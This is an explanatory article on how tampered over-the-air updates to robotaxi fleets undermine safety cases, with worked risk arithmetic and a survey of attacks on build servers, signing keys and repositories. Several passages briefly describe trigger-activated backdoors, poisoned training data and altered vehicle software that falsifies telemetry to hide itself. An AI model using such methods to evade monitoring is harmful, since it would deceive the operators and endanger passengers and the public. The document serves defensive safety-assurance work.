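# Cybersecurity of over-the-air updates and the safety case for AI-enabled vehicles

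## How AI-enabled vehicles are updated and what their safety cases claim

An over-the-air (OTA) update is software, model or configuration data that a manufacturer or fleet operator sends to a vehicle over a wireless network. Before such updates existed, a mechanic at a dealership had to load new software by hand. An AI-enabled vehicle uses a trained neural network for part of the driving, such as picking out pedestrians in a camera image, predicting where they will walk, or planning a path around them. The AI model is that network together with its weights, the numbers set by training, of which there are often many millions. Some of these vehicles only assist a human driver, for example by braking in an emergency. Others, like Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix and San Francisco, carry passengers without a human driver.

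A company needs evidence that an AI-enabled vehicle is safe enough for the road, and it gets most of it by testing specific versions of the software and AI model. An update replaces what was tested, which is fine as long as the company has tested the replacement too. But an attacker who gets into the update system can supply a replacement that nobody has tested.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

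A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) defines safety for Waymo as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and uses society's moral standards to determine what is unreasonable. Waymo built its case for driverless ride-hailing, so the case did not cover its goods-delivery business.

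A claim is a statement in the safety case that needs support. Evidence is whatever supports it, usually a test result or an analysis. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lays out the usual construction, which starts with one top claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

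*The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that must stop at a crossing if somebody is crossing. From this, engineers derive a requirement for the detector alone, which must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm of their true position. The paper argues that the example provides no general method for deriving a component's requirements from the car's. Showing that a detector meets the 50 cm target also leaves open whether 50 cm was the right target.

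Complete safety cases for AI models are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's model has to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and process at least ten images a second. The system can only brake, and only on simulated country roads, but its safety case still needed 34 separate items under AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. One of those items is the trained model itself, and several others are results of tests on that model, which do not show how a model with different weights would perform.

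Waymo has published its twelve criteria for approving a new release, but not the numerical targets (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025). Each approval applies to a specified configuration of hardware and software, on a particular vehicle platform and for a particular use. The validated configuration is the exact combination of software, model, settings and hardware to which the safety evidence applies.

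### Safety and cybersecurity

In the car industry, safety engineering deals with unintended harm. The standard ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers parts that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses people in unusual clothing. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, so they gave security a low priority in SMIRK.

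Cybersecurity deals with people who intend harm or want access they should not have. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but an attacker chooses the moment and can try again, so the risk has to be assessed differently. In the Waymo criteria, Favarò and colleagues assess ordinary hazards by how probable the cause is and how severe the harm could be. For attacks, they replace probability with how difficult the attack would be to develop and carry out, and still consider the consequences. They list cybersecurity and system safety as separate criteria.

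Dividing the work among specialists this way makes sense, but the two subjects still depend on each other, because the safety tests apply to particular files and security measures keep those files in place.

### The example fleet and what its update carries

A hypothetical operator has 10,000 robotaxis that each drive 200 miles a day, or two million miles in total. The cars run version 7 of a pedestrian-detection model, and the operator wants to replace it with version 8. The fleet is between two and three times the size of the recall in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles.

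An update like this seldom contains only program code. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) also lists maps, calibrations, models and driving policies. Version 8 brings new weights and, in this example, a new threshold. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the car treats the object as a person if the score is above the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold, the car disregards more doubtful detections but brakes for fewer shadows. Calibration data records the position and direction of each camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so that the software can convert a position in an image into a position on the road. A detailed map supplies lanes and crossings.

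A small change to any of these can affect other parts of the car. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe how a new pedestrian classifier might change the car's path by altering the timing of messages to the planner, the software that chooses the path. A new planner may also expect map information that the old map lacks. They advise shipping the weights, the code that processes data before and after the model, and the calibrations as one signed package, and installing either everything in a release or nothing. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds an analysis of how each update affects safety, followed by a matching revision of the safety case.

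### From training to a signed file

Version 8 begins with sensor data from the vehicles. Engineers label and prepare the data, train the network on it, and compare candidate models. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a registry stores each model that passes, along with its version number, measured performance, and hardware and software requirements.

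The build step then produces the files that will run in the car. A car's computer has less memory and processing power than a data centre, so engineers often use a smaller network or compress the weights. This can reduce accuracy. *AdaptAV* (2026) gives an example in which the smaller of two networks missed a pedestrian crossing the road. Somebody therefore has to test the version that will ship, even if a larger model has already been tested in the data centre.

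Engineers test new software in layers. They replay recorded drives through it, run it through simulated scenarios, and run it in "shadow mode" on real cars, where it processes live sensor data without controlling the car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for test data that was not used to train the model and for testers who are independent of the developers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts, counts collisions and serious injuries, and compares the totals with its acceptance criteria. Waymo also checks the simulator against test-track runs with the same software.

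At Waymo, the owner of each test method then writes a report, a steering committee drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects the release. The board also sets how quickly the release may spread and how many miles the fleet may drive with it.

Suppose the invented operator approves version 8. The cars will receive the file over a phone network and must check that it is the one the operator approved. Two cryptographic tools let them do this.

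A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone alters a single weight, the hash changes completely, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash alone is not enough, though, because an attacker who swaps the file can compute a new hash and send that too.

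The operator creates a pair of keys, which are mathematically linked large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in every car. The operator uses the private key to compute a signature from an update file's hash. A car can use the public key to check that the signature fits the hash, but neither the car nor anyone who steals that key can use it to produce a new signature. This process, called code signing, shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since. In practice, the operator may sign a short list with the hash and size of each file, as in Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle updates.

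A signature shows only that somebody with the private key approved these exact bytes. Evidence about whether the model inside detects pedestrians comes only from the tests.

### From the server to the car and back

The operator uploads the signed package to a server that stores releases, and another service assigns it to vehicles. Assigning it requires a database of what each car contains, because a fleet may mix model years, sensors and computers, and one package may not suit every car. Version 8 goes first to a small group of cars, called the canary group, and goes to the others only if nothing looks wrong.

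The download can be gigabytes in size, so operators often save data by sending only the differences between the old and new files, which the car fetches in the background. The car then computes the download's hash and checks the signature with its stored public key. Bhattacharjee and Shi want further checks before activation: enough battery and storage, matching message formats, and, for a model, acceptable speed and accuracy.

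The car installs the update only when it is parked and has no passengers. Many systems divide storage into two halves, known as A/B partitions. The car writes the new software to the idle half while version 7 continues to run from the other. To activate version 8, the car switches halves. At start-up, a further check called secure boot blocks software that is not authentic. If the new version fails, the car can switch back.

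Finally, the car reports which version it runs and how it is driving. The operator compares cars on version 8 with cars still on version 7, looking for problems such as unexpected braking or system restarts, and can stop the rollout or restore the old version. Waymo also uses this stage to test the approval, by checking whether the release performs on the road as predicted during the review.

The update infrastructure is everything that builds, signs, stores, assigns, delivers and installs updates. The sequence above relies heavily on Bhattacharjee and Shi's article, which is an overview of good practice and includes no count of how many operators follow every step.

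### Updates as a safety measure

Waymo's recall record suggests that a careful operator should not keep updates to a minimum.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because the cars could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reports 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. The recall covered all software versions before the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo installed that release across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December, so every affected car had the fix more than four months before Waymo filed the recall. Waymo stated that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gave no figure.

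The case is slightly weaker evidence for wireless delivery than people claim. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the fix as an OTA update, but later in the same article they say the work was done in Waymo's central garage, where software and maps were changed together. The filing does not mention how the update was delivered. It does show that new software can deal with a hazard across a whole fleet in seven weeks.

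Waymo has since responded faster. After a robotaxi drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company installed an interim software update on all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, according to Fox Business. It also kept its cars off freeways while it had no fix ready for cars entering closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

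A fix can also fall short. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator is asking whether the remedy worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software. An operator can use a version number to confirm that an update was installed, but still has to show that the update removed the danger.

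### Which computers receive updates

A conventional car contains dozens of computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), most with a single job. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from this layout to a powerful central computer and a few controllers that each manage one zone of the car, partly because the older layout makes OTA updates inefficient. In the invented fleet, version 8 goes to the central computer.

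Many safety-critical controllers cannot be updated over the air. Most carmakers designed their update systems around the infotainment screen and the unit that handles the car's wireless connection, according to the eSync Alliance in Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*. Brake, steering and driver-assistance controllers usually come from separate suppliers, each with its own way of loading software, and many get new software only when the car is serviced, or never. The alliance is an industry body with an interest in promoting OTA updates, and it gives no figures for how many controllers this affects. Still, some ECUs are technically hard to update remotely because their processors are too weak for public-key cryptography, they have too little storage to undo a bad installation, or they sit on a slow internal network. Uptane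 prohibits OTA updates to ECUs that perform no verification.

This keeps remote attackers from using the update system to rewrite those controllers directly. It also means that fixing a flaw in one may require a workshop visit, and the car can stay exposed for months.

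## How a compromised update invalidates a safety case

If an attacker alters version 8 on its way to the robotaxis, the operator's test results for version 8 will still be correct, but the cars will be running different software.

### An outline safety case with an attacker in it

Safety engineers have traditionally written safety cases without accounting for deliberate harm. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined an outline case claim by claim to see what would change if they did account for it. Their case concerns a small device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. The top claim is that the device, once in use, delivers its service "OK", meaning that it does its job, people can operate it, and it is safe.

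The case makes one claim about the present and another about the future. The device is OK at present if the hospital bought a good device, somebody has configured it correctly, and its users have had the right training. Trust in the purchased device comes from an evaluation of one example, so the case needs a claim that the example was good and another that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device. The claim about the future is that the device will cope with later events, such as a part failing or conditions changing around it.

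Adding an attacker to a safety case does not change the hazards, since an overdose is the same hazard whether or not someone causes it deliberately. It does change how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident, and several claims must be rewritten. The original claim about the future covered only non-malicious events, so Bloomfield and colleagues extend it to malicious ones. They add a claim about confidentiality, because product details can help someone prepare an attack. They also extend the search for vulnerabilities to the engineers' own tools, which could insert malicious code, and to people who might deliberately withhold what they find.

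The claim of equivalence needs no new wording, but they single it out as particularly significant for security. They call it "tricky" to support after "small" changes to a digital system, even without an attacker.

### Equivalence after every update

A robotaxi's safety case applies to the validated configuration, so it depends on the update infrastructure installing that same configuration on every vehicle. A pump goes through its supply chain only once, but a robotaxi's software is delivered again with every update. If the operator sends one release a month to 10,000 vehicles, the installed software has to match the validated configuration in 120,000 installations a year.

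A car can compare hashes to check that its copy of a file is identical to a reference copy, whereas somebody has to judge whether the slight differences between two pumps from the same factory matter. But the check only helps if the reference hash belongs to the file that the engineers tested. If an attacker swaps the weights after the tests and before the signing, every car will correctly confirm that it has the file the operator signed, even though the engineers never tested that file. A car can also have the right weights but the wrong configuration, such as a detection threshold that nobody tested with those weights.

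Evidence about accidents doesn't carry over to attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has changed anything. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Similarly, if an operator has delivered updates for years without a corrupted file, that is good evidence that the network is reliable but very weak evidence about what would happen if someone tried to corrupt a file.

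Legitimate updates also weaken the old evidence, but engineers can often still use part of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much an old driving record should count once circumstances have changed. In their worked example, the car stays the same and the season changes. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder half of the year and 9% in the warmer half, so they assume 90% confidence that the warmer half is no more dangerous. Under this and a few other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months count as much as about 120 from the warmer months.

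They leave software updates to future work, but the same reasoning might apply there. The operator could list what changed between versions 7 and 8 and argue that version 8 is no worse. With an attacker's file, the operator has no basis for anything like the 90%, because nobody at the company knows what changed and the attacker may have wanted the car to behave worse.

### A false claim and an unsupported claim

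A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, weakens or invalidates a claim. In an example from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), the claim is that a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is that the battery monitor might be out of calibration. The battery may well be full, but the pilot can't confirm this from the monitor.

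Gohar and colleagues gathered defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers and sorted them into seven categories, one of which covers deliberate attacks. They point out that an attack can defeat claims that aren't about security, such as a claim that engineers have verified the system's configuration.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accurate. *Assurance 2.0* and similar methods involve looking for both, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence itself.

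One attack on version 8 could produce all of these defeaters. Suppose engineers extract an altered model from a car and find that it misses half the pedestrians in a standard test. That rebuts the claim that the car detects pedestrians. If they know only that the car's model file differs from the tested one, they have an undercutting defeater, because the test results are sound but belong to another model. If the attacker also had access to the test database, the results themselves are suspect. The altered model might even detect pedestrians better than the original, in which case the claim would be true but still unsupported.

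The distinction matters when an operator learns that somebody has stolen its signing key, even if no car has behaved oddly. The thief may never have used the key, and all 10,000 cars may be running the genuine version 8. But a valid signature no longer shows that the operator approved the file. The operator has therefore lost that reason for believing the claim of equivalence for every car, although it hasn't learned that the claim is false.

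*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI models, describes a rule that the top claim has no support until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Under this rule, a lack of incidents is not enough reason to keep driving after a signing key is stolen, and the theft would be hard to accept as a residual doubt.

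### Redundant channels that share an update

The claim of equivalence is the most vulnerable, but an attacker who controls an update can also invalidate claims about the car's protection against its own errors.

Engineers often give a car two ways to detect the same danger, such as a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters.

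If an attacker's package blinds both detectors, and one encounter in 100,000 happens while a car is running it, the pair fails at least once in 100,000 encounters, about a thousand times as often as the engineers calculated. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that should back each other up. Bhattacharjee and Shi's advice to ship weights, code and calibrations as one signed package is sensible for compatibility, but it also gives those parts a common cause of failure.

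*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises engineers not to assume that failures are independent and to measure the correlation by experiment where they can. Engineers can drive through fog and count how often both detectors fail, but this method doesn't work for an attacker who replaces both detectors. The paper also recommends diverse components, while warning that more components can give an attacker more to attack.

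Attackers have already targeted a safety system and the system it protects at the same time. *Security Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, 2019), a set of lecture slides, describes the Triton malware, which investigators found at a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in 2017. The intruders had been inside for more than two years and tampered with both the process controls and the safety system. The example doesn't involve a vehicle, and the slides don't mention an update channel. But multiplying the two systems' failure rates together would have underestimated the risk of both failing, because the same intruders could tamper with both.

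### The fallback and the permitted conditions

A safety case usually relies on a fallback in case the driving software fails. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one channel proposes how to drive, a checker approves or rejects the proposal, and a selector can hand control to a fallback that puts the car in a minimal-risk state, for example by stopping it.

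An attacker could make the checker approve everything or, less obviously, leave the fallback intact and trigger it at a bad moment. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed a research vehicle that makes an emergency stop when its advanced cruise control fails. They found that false data sent to the planner could make the vehicle drive into obstacles its lidar had already detected, or apply the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. They expect production vehicles to be better protected. Even so, an emergency stop is safe only if the car stops somewhere sensible. If 10,000 robotaxis stopped at once, they could block a city's ambulances even if none of them hit anybody.

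*Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) calls for redundant measures that keep a car safe even after an attacker has compromised an update. These measures only help if the same update can't replace them.

A safety case also applies only to particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which engineers call the operational design domain. The car relies on software and map data to determine whether it is inside that domain. Waymo made its fleet safer by keeping its cars off freeways, without changing how any car drove. An attacker could make a car less safe in the same way, by changing a boundary on the map or raising the limit for heavy rain. The pedestrian tests would still apply to the car's detector, but the car would be driving in conditions where nobody had tested it.

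Small changes in conditions also matter to the statistics. Salako and Muhammad's example counts failures only under narrow driving conditions, such as dry city streets in daytime at 10 to 15 metres a second with software version 5.2. Data from other conditions or software versions are excluded.

### Monitoring and timely repair

An operator relies on reports from its cars to notice when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats data from the field as the main source for keeping a safety argument valid after release. But software in the car generates those reports, so an attacker who has replaced that software can make the car report the expected version and normal braking while it runs something else. The operator would then see what looks like a successful rollout.

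A report can mislead without being completely fabricated. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. They show that if the log records only "four failures", without separating the two types, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An attacker could make the log more misleading by deleting the two missed dangers, leaving only the needless interventions. Salako and Muhammad don't model wrong labels, including forged ones.

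Bloomfield's slides recommend an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, but note that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". In practice, an operator has to accept some source without further evidence, preferably one that the suspect software can't rewrite.

The last claim on the list is that the operator will fix faults in time. Waymo released an interim fix on the same day as the flooded-road incident. An attacker can prevent such fixes by blocking updates, without changing any code, so every car keeps running the version the operator approved. Suppose a newly discovered fault raises the invented fleet's serious-crash rate from one per ten million miles to one per million. At two million miles a day, each day without a fix adds about 1.8 serious crashes.

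A compromised update system is also hard to repair, because the operator would normally send the fix through that same system. The operator can either trust a channel that has just failed or take the cars off the road until mechanics have worked on them in person.

Repair also gets harder with age. In the outline case for the pump, Bloomfield and colleagues note that protections weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten how long equipment can stay in service. A claim that was reasonable when the operator bought the cars may no longer hold while they are still in use.

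### What crash-free miles can prove

The invented fleet makes it possible to compare the risk that tests measure with the risk from an attack. All the crash rates below are assumptions.

Suppose a car has a serious crash with probability r in each mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n. At any higher crash rate, a fleet would drive that far without a serious crash less than 5% of the time.

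*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) suggests one crash per ten million miles as a plausible target for autonomous vehicles, which would take 30 million miles without a crash to demonstrate.

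The hypothetical fleet drives 30 million miles in 15 days. A test fleet of 100 cars, running around the clock at 25 miles an hour, would need 500 days. The test is also harder to pass than it looks, because a fleet whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ per mile would average three serious crashes over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none.

Other evidence can reduce the mileage a safety case needs. Zhao and colleagues show that meeting Kalra and Paddock's target takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. With only 10% confidence, their cautious method requires 476 million. They suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems that back up the neural networks and are easier to verify. If an attacker can replace those systems through the same update, the update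 can invalidate the starting confidence as well as the mileage evidence.

All of these miles are evidence about one particular version of the car. Zhao and colleagues note that assuming a constant crash rate is appropriate for a vehicle that doesn't change, and that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. The operator has driven no test miles with an attacker's version.

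### How much compromised driving is too much

Let r₀ be the serious-crash rate with the tested software, r₁ the rate while an attacker's software is running, and q the share of all miles that the fleet drives in that compromised state. The overall rate is

(1 − q)r₀ + q r₁.

If r₀ is 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per mile, a fleet that drives 730 million miles a year has about 73 serious crashes a year without any attack. If r₁ is 10⁻³, or one serious crash per thousand miles, a car that drives 200 miles a day has one about every five days, which is far from the worst an attacker could do.

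Suppose the operator wants attacks to add no more than a tenth of r₀. Then q × 10⁻³ must stay below 10⁻⁸, so q must stay below 10⁻⁵, or one mile in 100,000. For this fleet, the limit is 7,300 compromised miles a year. One compromised car would drive that far in about five weeks, and the whole fleet would in about five minutes.

The limit depends heavily on r₁, which nobody knows. A criminal who wants a ransom may not want to crash anything, but careless changes to a car's software can also be dangerous. An attacker who wants crashes could aim for a higher rate. The table uses the same r₀ and the same limit of a tenth, and assumes the fleet's driving is spread evenly over the day.

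| Serious-crash rate while compromised (assumed) | Largest acceptable share of miles | Equivalent time for the whole fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 minutes |
| 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |

Driving more test miles doesn't help with any of this. Engineers test the genuine version 8, and the chance that it completes those miles without a crash depends only on r₀. The result would be the same whether attackers were going to control the fleet for a second next year or for a month. The operator could drive a billion test miles, get an excellent estimate of r₀, and still know nothing about q. (Some attacks would escape even a test of the altered file, because a backdoor in the model appears only when a chosen trigger is present.)

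### Crashes that happen together

An average also doesn't show when the crashes happen. Suppose somebody compromises the whole fleet for one day every 274 years, on average. That exactly meets the limit, because one day in 274 years is one part in 100,000. Averaged over the years, this adds 7.3 serious crashes a year to the usual 73, but all 2,000 of the extra crashes happen on that one day.

In practice, an operator would probably notice much sooner, because the fleet would have a serious crash about every 43 seconds. If the operator stopped every car within an hour, there would still be about 83 serious crashes, more than in a normal year, and ambulances would have to respond to all of them at once.

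If ordinary crashes are independent and average one every five days across the fleet, two or more should happen on the same day about six times a year, and ten on the same day about once in a hundred billion years. Real crashes aren't fully independent, because an ice storm affects many cars at once, but a storm doesn't reach every city where the company operates, as an update can. A safety case that reports only crashes per mile doesn't distinguish 80 crashes in an hour from 80 spread over a year, a difference that would matter to a regulator or a hospital.

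### Whether an attack has a probability

Many security engineers would object that q isn't a meaningful number, because attackers change their methods in response to defenses. The Waymo criteria avoid this problem by rating how difficult attacks are.

An attack-free record wouldn't be enough to show that whole-fleet attacks are rare. If an operator's vehicles drive 730 million miles in a year without an attack, the result is closer to a single observation than to 730 million independent tests, because one decision by one attacker could have affected every mile. Even if each year counted as an independent trial, ten years without an attack would still be compatible with a 26% chance of one in the next year. To show that whole-fleet attacks happen less than once in 274 years, the operator would need about 820 attack-free years, assuming attackers learned nothing in that time.

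The objection is right that nobody can give a precise value for q, but that doesn't justify leaving attacks out of the safety case. An operator that quotes r₀ as its fleet's crash rate is in effect assuming that q is zero, and it has no evidence for that assumption.

The formula is also useful without an estimate of q. The share of compromised miles depends on how often attacks succeed, how many cars each one reaches and how long it lasts. Engineers can't measure how often attacks will succeed in advance, but they can limit each attack's reach and duration, and rehearse the response. If a successful attack compromises the whole fleet for a day, the limit allows one every 274 years. If the operator can end it within an hour, the limit allows one every 11 years. Nobody can prove that either frequency is realistic, but the faster response lets the operator stay within the limit with 24 times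 as many attacks.

The other reply is to state the assumptions about attackers in the safety case itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want an explicit threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what resources they have and which outside protections the case relies on. The claim is then that the fleet is acceptably safe against attackers with specified abilities and limits. In the analysis of the research vehicle, they assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the system, because once a car is on sale, anyone can buy one, take it apart and practise on it. Writing this assumption down makes it much easier for readers to challenge.

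The weakness of a conditional claim is that its condition may be false. An operator who assumes that no employee will ever misuse the signing key can prove a great deal, but passengers also need protection from attacks outside the threat model. The 2013 outline case distinguishes the threats that designers plan for from those beyond the plan, which include known threats that designers dismissed as incredible and threats nobody has thought of. It predicts that the threats beyond the plan will be the harder problem.

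*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that whoever dismisses a defeater should record the reason and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reassess the decision when circumstances change. For example, if the operator dismissed the possibility of a stolen signing key because only two employees could use the key, the record should include that number. If a contractor later gains access too, that reason no longer holds, even if nobody has stolen the key.

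## Attacks on manufacturers' and suppliers' update servers

An attacker might target the build server, the file repository or the server that assigns updates to cars, as well as the signing key. Contractors may run some of these systems, and many employees can log in to them. How much damage an attacker can do depends on which part they control and which checks come afterwards.

### Where the reported weaknesses are

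In a *Software Quality Journal* paper, Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 weaknesses in automotive software that came to light between January 2022 and September 2024. The largest group, 36.2%, was in the phone apps, websites and cloud services that connect to cars, followed by software inside the car at 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The share in these external applications was nearly three times as large as in earlier research, and 16% of the weaknesses were rated "critical", the top severity level, up from 5%, according to New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

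*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) reports a similar shift from 2022 onwards among 1,663 weaknesses. The two studies share authors and cover some of the same years, so they aren't independent.

These are counts of reports, and part of the shift may come from researchers examining cloud services more closely. Few of the weaknesses seem to have led to attacks. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. Basu also stressed that many flaws don't give attackers remote access or a way to reach the driving controls.

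The study also doesn't count flaws in update servers specifically, because its external group includes ordinary customer apps. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* makes the stronger claim that the greatest risk in OTA systems lies in the cloud systems that build, sign and distribute software. The 413 reports are consistent with that claim but can't establish it. A better reason to worry about the servers is that an attacker who breaks into the right one might control 10,000 robotaxis, rather than the one they would get by breaking into a single vehicle.

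### Source code and the build system

An attacker who can edit the source code gets their change into a new version before anyone has tested it. The operator then tests, approves and signs the altered version. Every hash matches, and the claim that the cars run the same software the engineers tested is true.

Simulations and test drives cover only the situations engineers think of. If an attacker adds code that does nothing until a certain date, or until the car reaches a certain street, the test results will probably look normal. Poisoned training data can hide similar behavior in the AI model.

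The main obstacle to inserting malicious code is code review, in which a second engineer reads each change. An attacker who controls the build server can bypass review, because reviewers read the source code, while the server produces the files that run in the car and can add instructions that appear in no source file. To catch this, the operator can build the same source on a second, separately managed machine and compare the hashes of the two builds. Making two untampered builds identical takes some work, since build tools often insert details such as the time of day. Testing the exact file that will ship also prevents the attacker from tampering with a second, untested build.

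An attacker can also get in through code that the operator didn't write. Car software includes many libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as opening an image file. Basu and her colleagues ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicle software or to develop it, and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Some of the projects used the same libraries, so one flaw could affect several products. The risk is smaller than this number suggests, because a project can include a vulnerable library without any car containing a version that an attacker could exploit, as Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* points out. The researchers also acknowledged limits in their sample and the scanners.

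David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs the security company Mayhem, says that Audi sold cars until at least 2024 with software that had well-known vulnerabilities, such as the image library FreeImage. He is quoted in Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025).

A malicious library can do harm without an attacker having to find and exploit a flaw in it. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that compromised libraries and badly configured build systems could cause errors that spread from a car's perception software to its planning and control, ending in an unsafe manoeuvre. This is plausible because the planner acts on whatever objects the perception software reports.

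An attack at this stage can reach every car that receives the release. Suppose the operator first sends version 8 to a canary group of 100 cars, and the attacker's code immediately starts causing one serious crash per thousand miles. The group would have about 20 serious crashes a day, so the operator would stop the rollout within hours. But at that crash rate the fleet can tolerate only 7,300 compromised miles a year, and the 100 cars would drive that far in less than nine hours. If the code instead activates on a set date next month, the canary group will look normal and all 10,000 cars will get the release.

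### The signing service and its keys

An attacker who copies the private key can sign any file, and the cars will accept the signature. The attacker can do this months later on their own computer, without leaving any record in the operator's logs.

An attacker who steals a signing key still needs a way to get a malicious file to the cars, such as access to the repository, control of a car's network connection, or a few minutes of physical access to a parked car. A stolen key is therefore most dangerous when combined with a second break-in, which might have been fairly harmless without the key.

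An attacker who can submit files to the signing service but hasn't stolen the private key can sign new files only until the operator locks them out. The service should log every file it signs so that engineers can compare the log with the list of approved releases, which works only if the attacker can't edit the log. Companies often keep the private key in a device that computes signatures but never releases the key, which makes it much harder to steal. They can also divide the authority to sign among several keys.

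A stolen private key threatens every vehicle that holds the matching public key. If the operator uses the same key for its robotaxis and a fleet of delivery vans, the theft affects both. The operator has to give each vehicle a new public key, and until it does, that vehicle can't distinguish the thief's files from the operator's.

### The file repository

An attacker with write access to the repository can replace version 8 with a file of their own, but cars that check signatures properly will refuse to install it.

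The attacker can still block a safety fix by deleting it, at least until the operator restores the file. The attacker could also mount a rollback attack by offering an old, validly signed release with known flaws. With read access, the attacker can copy the model and search in private for images it misinterprets.

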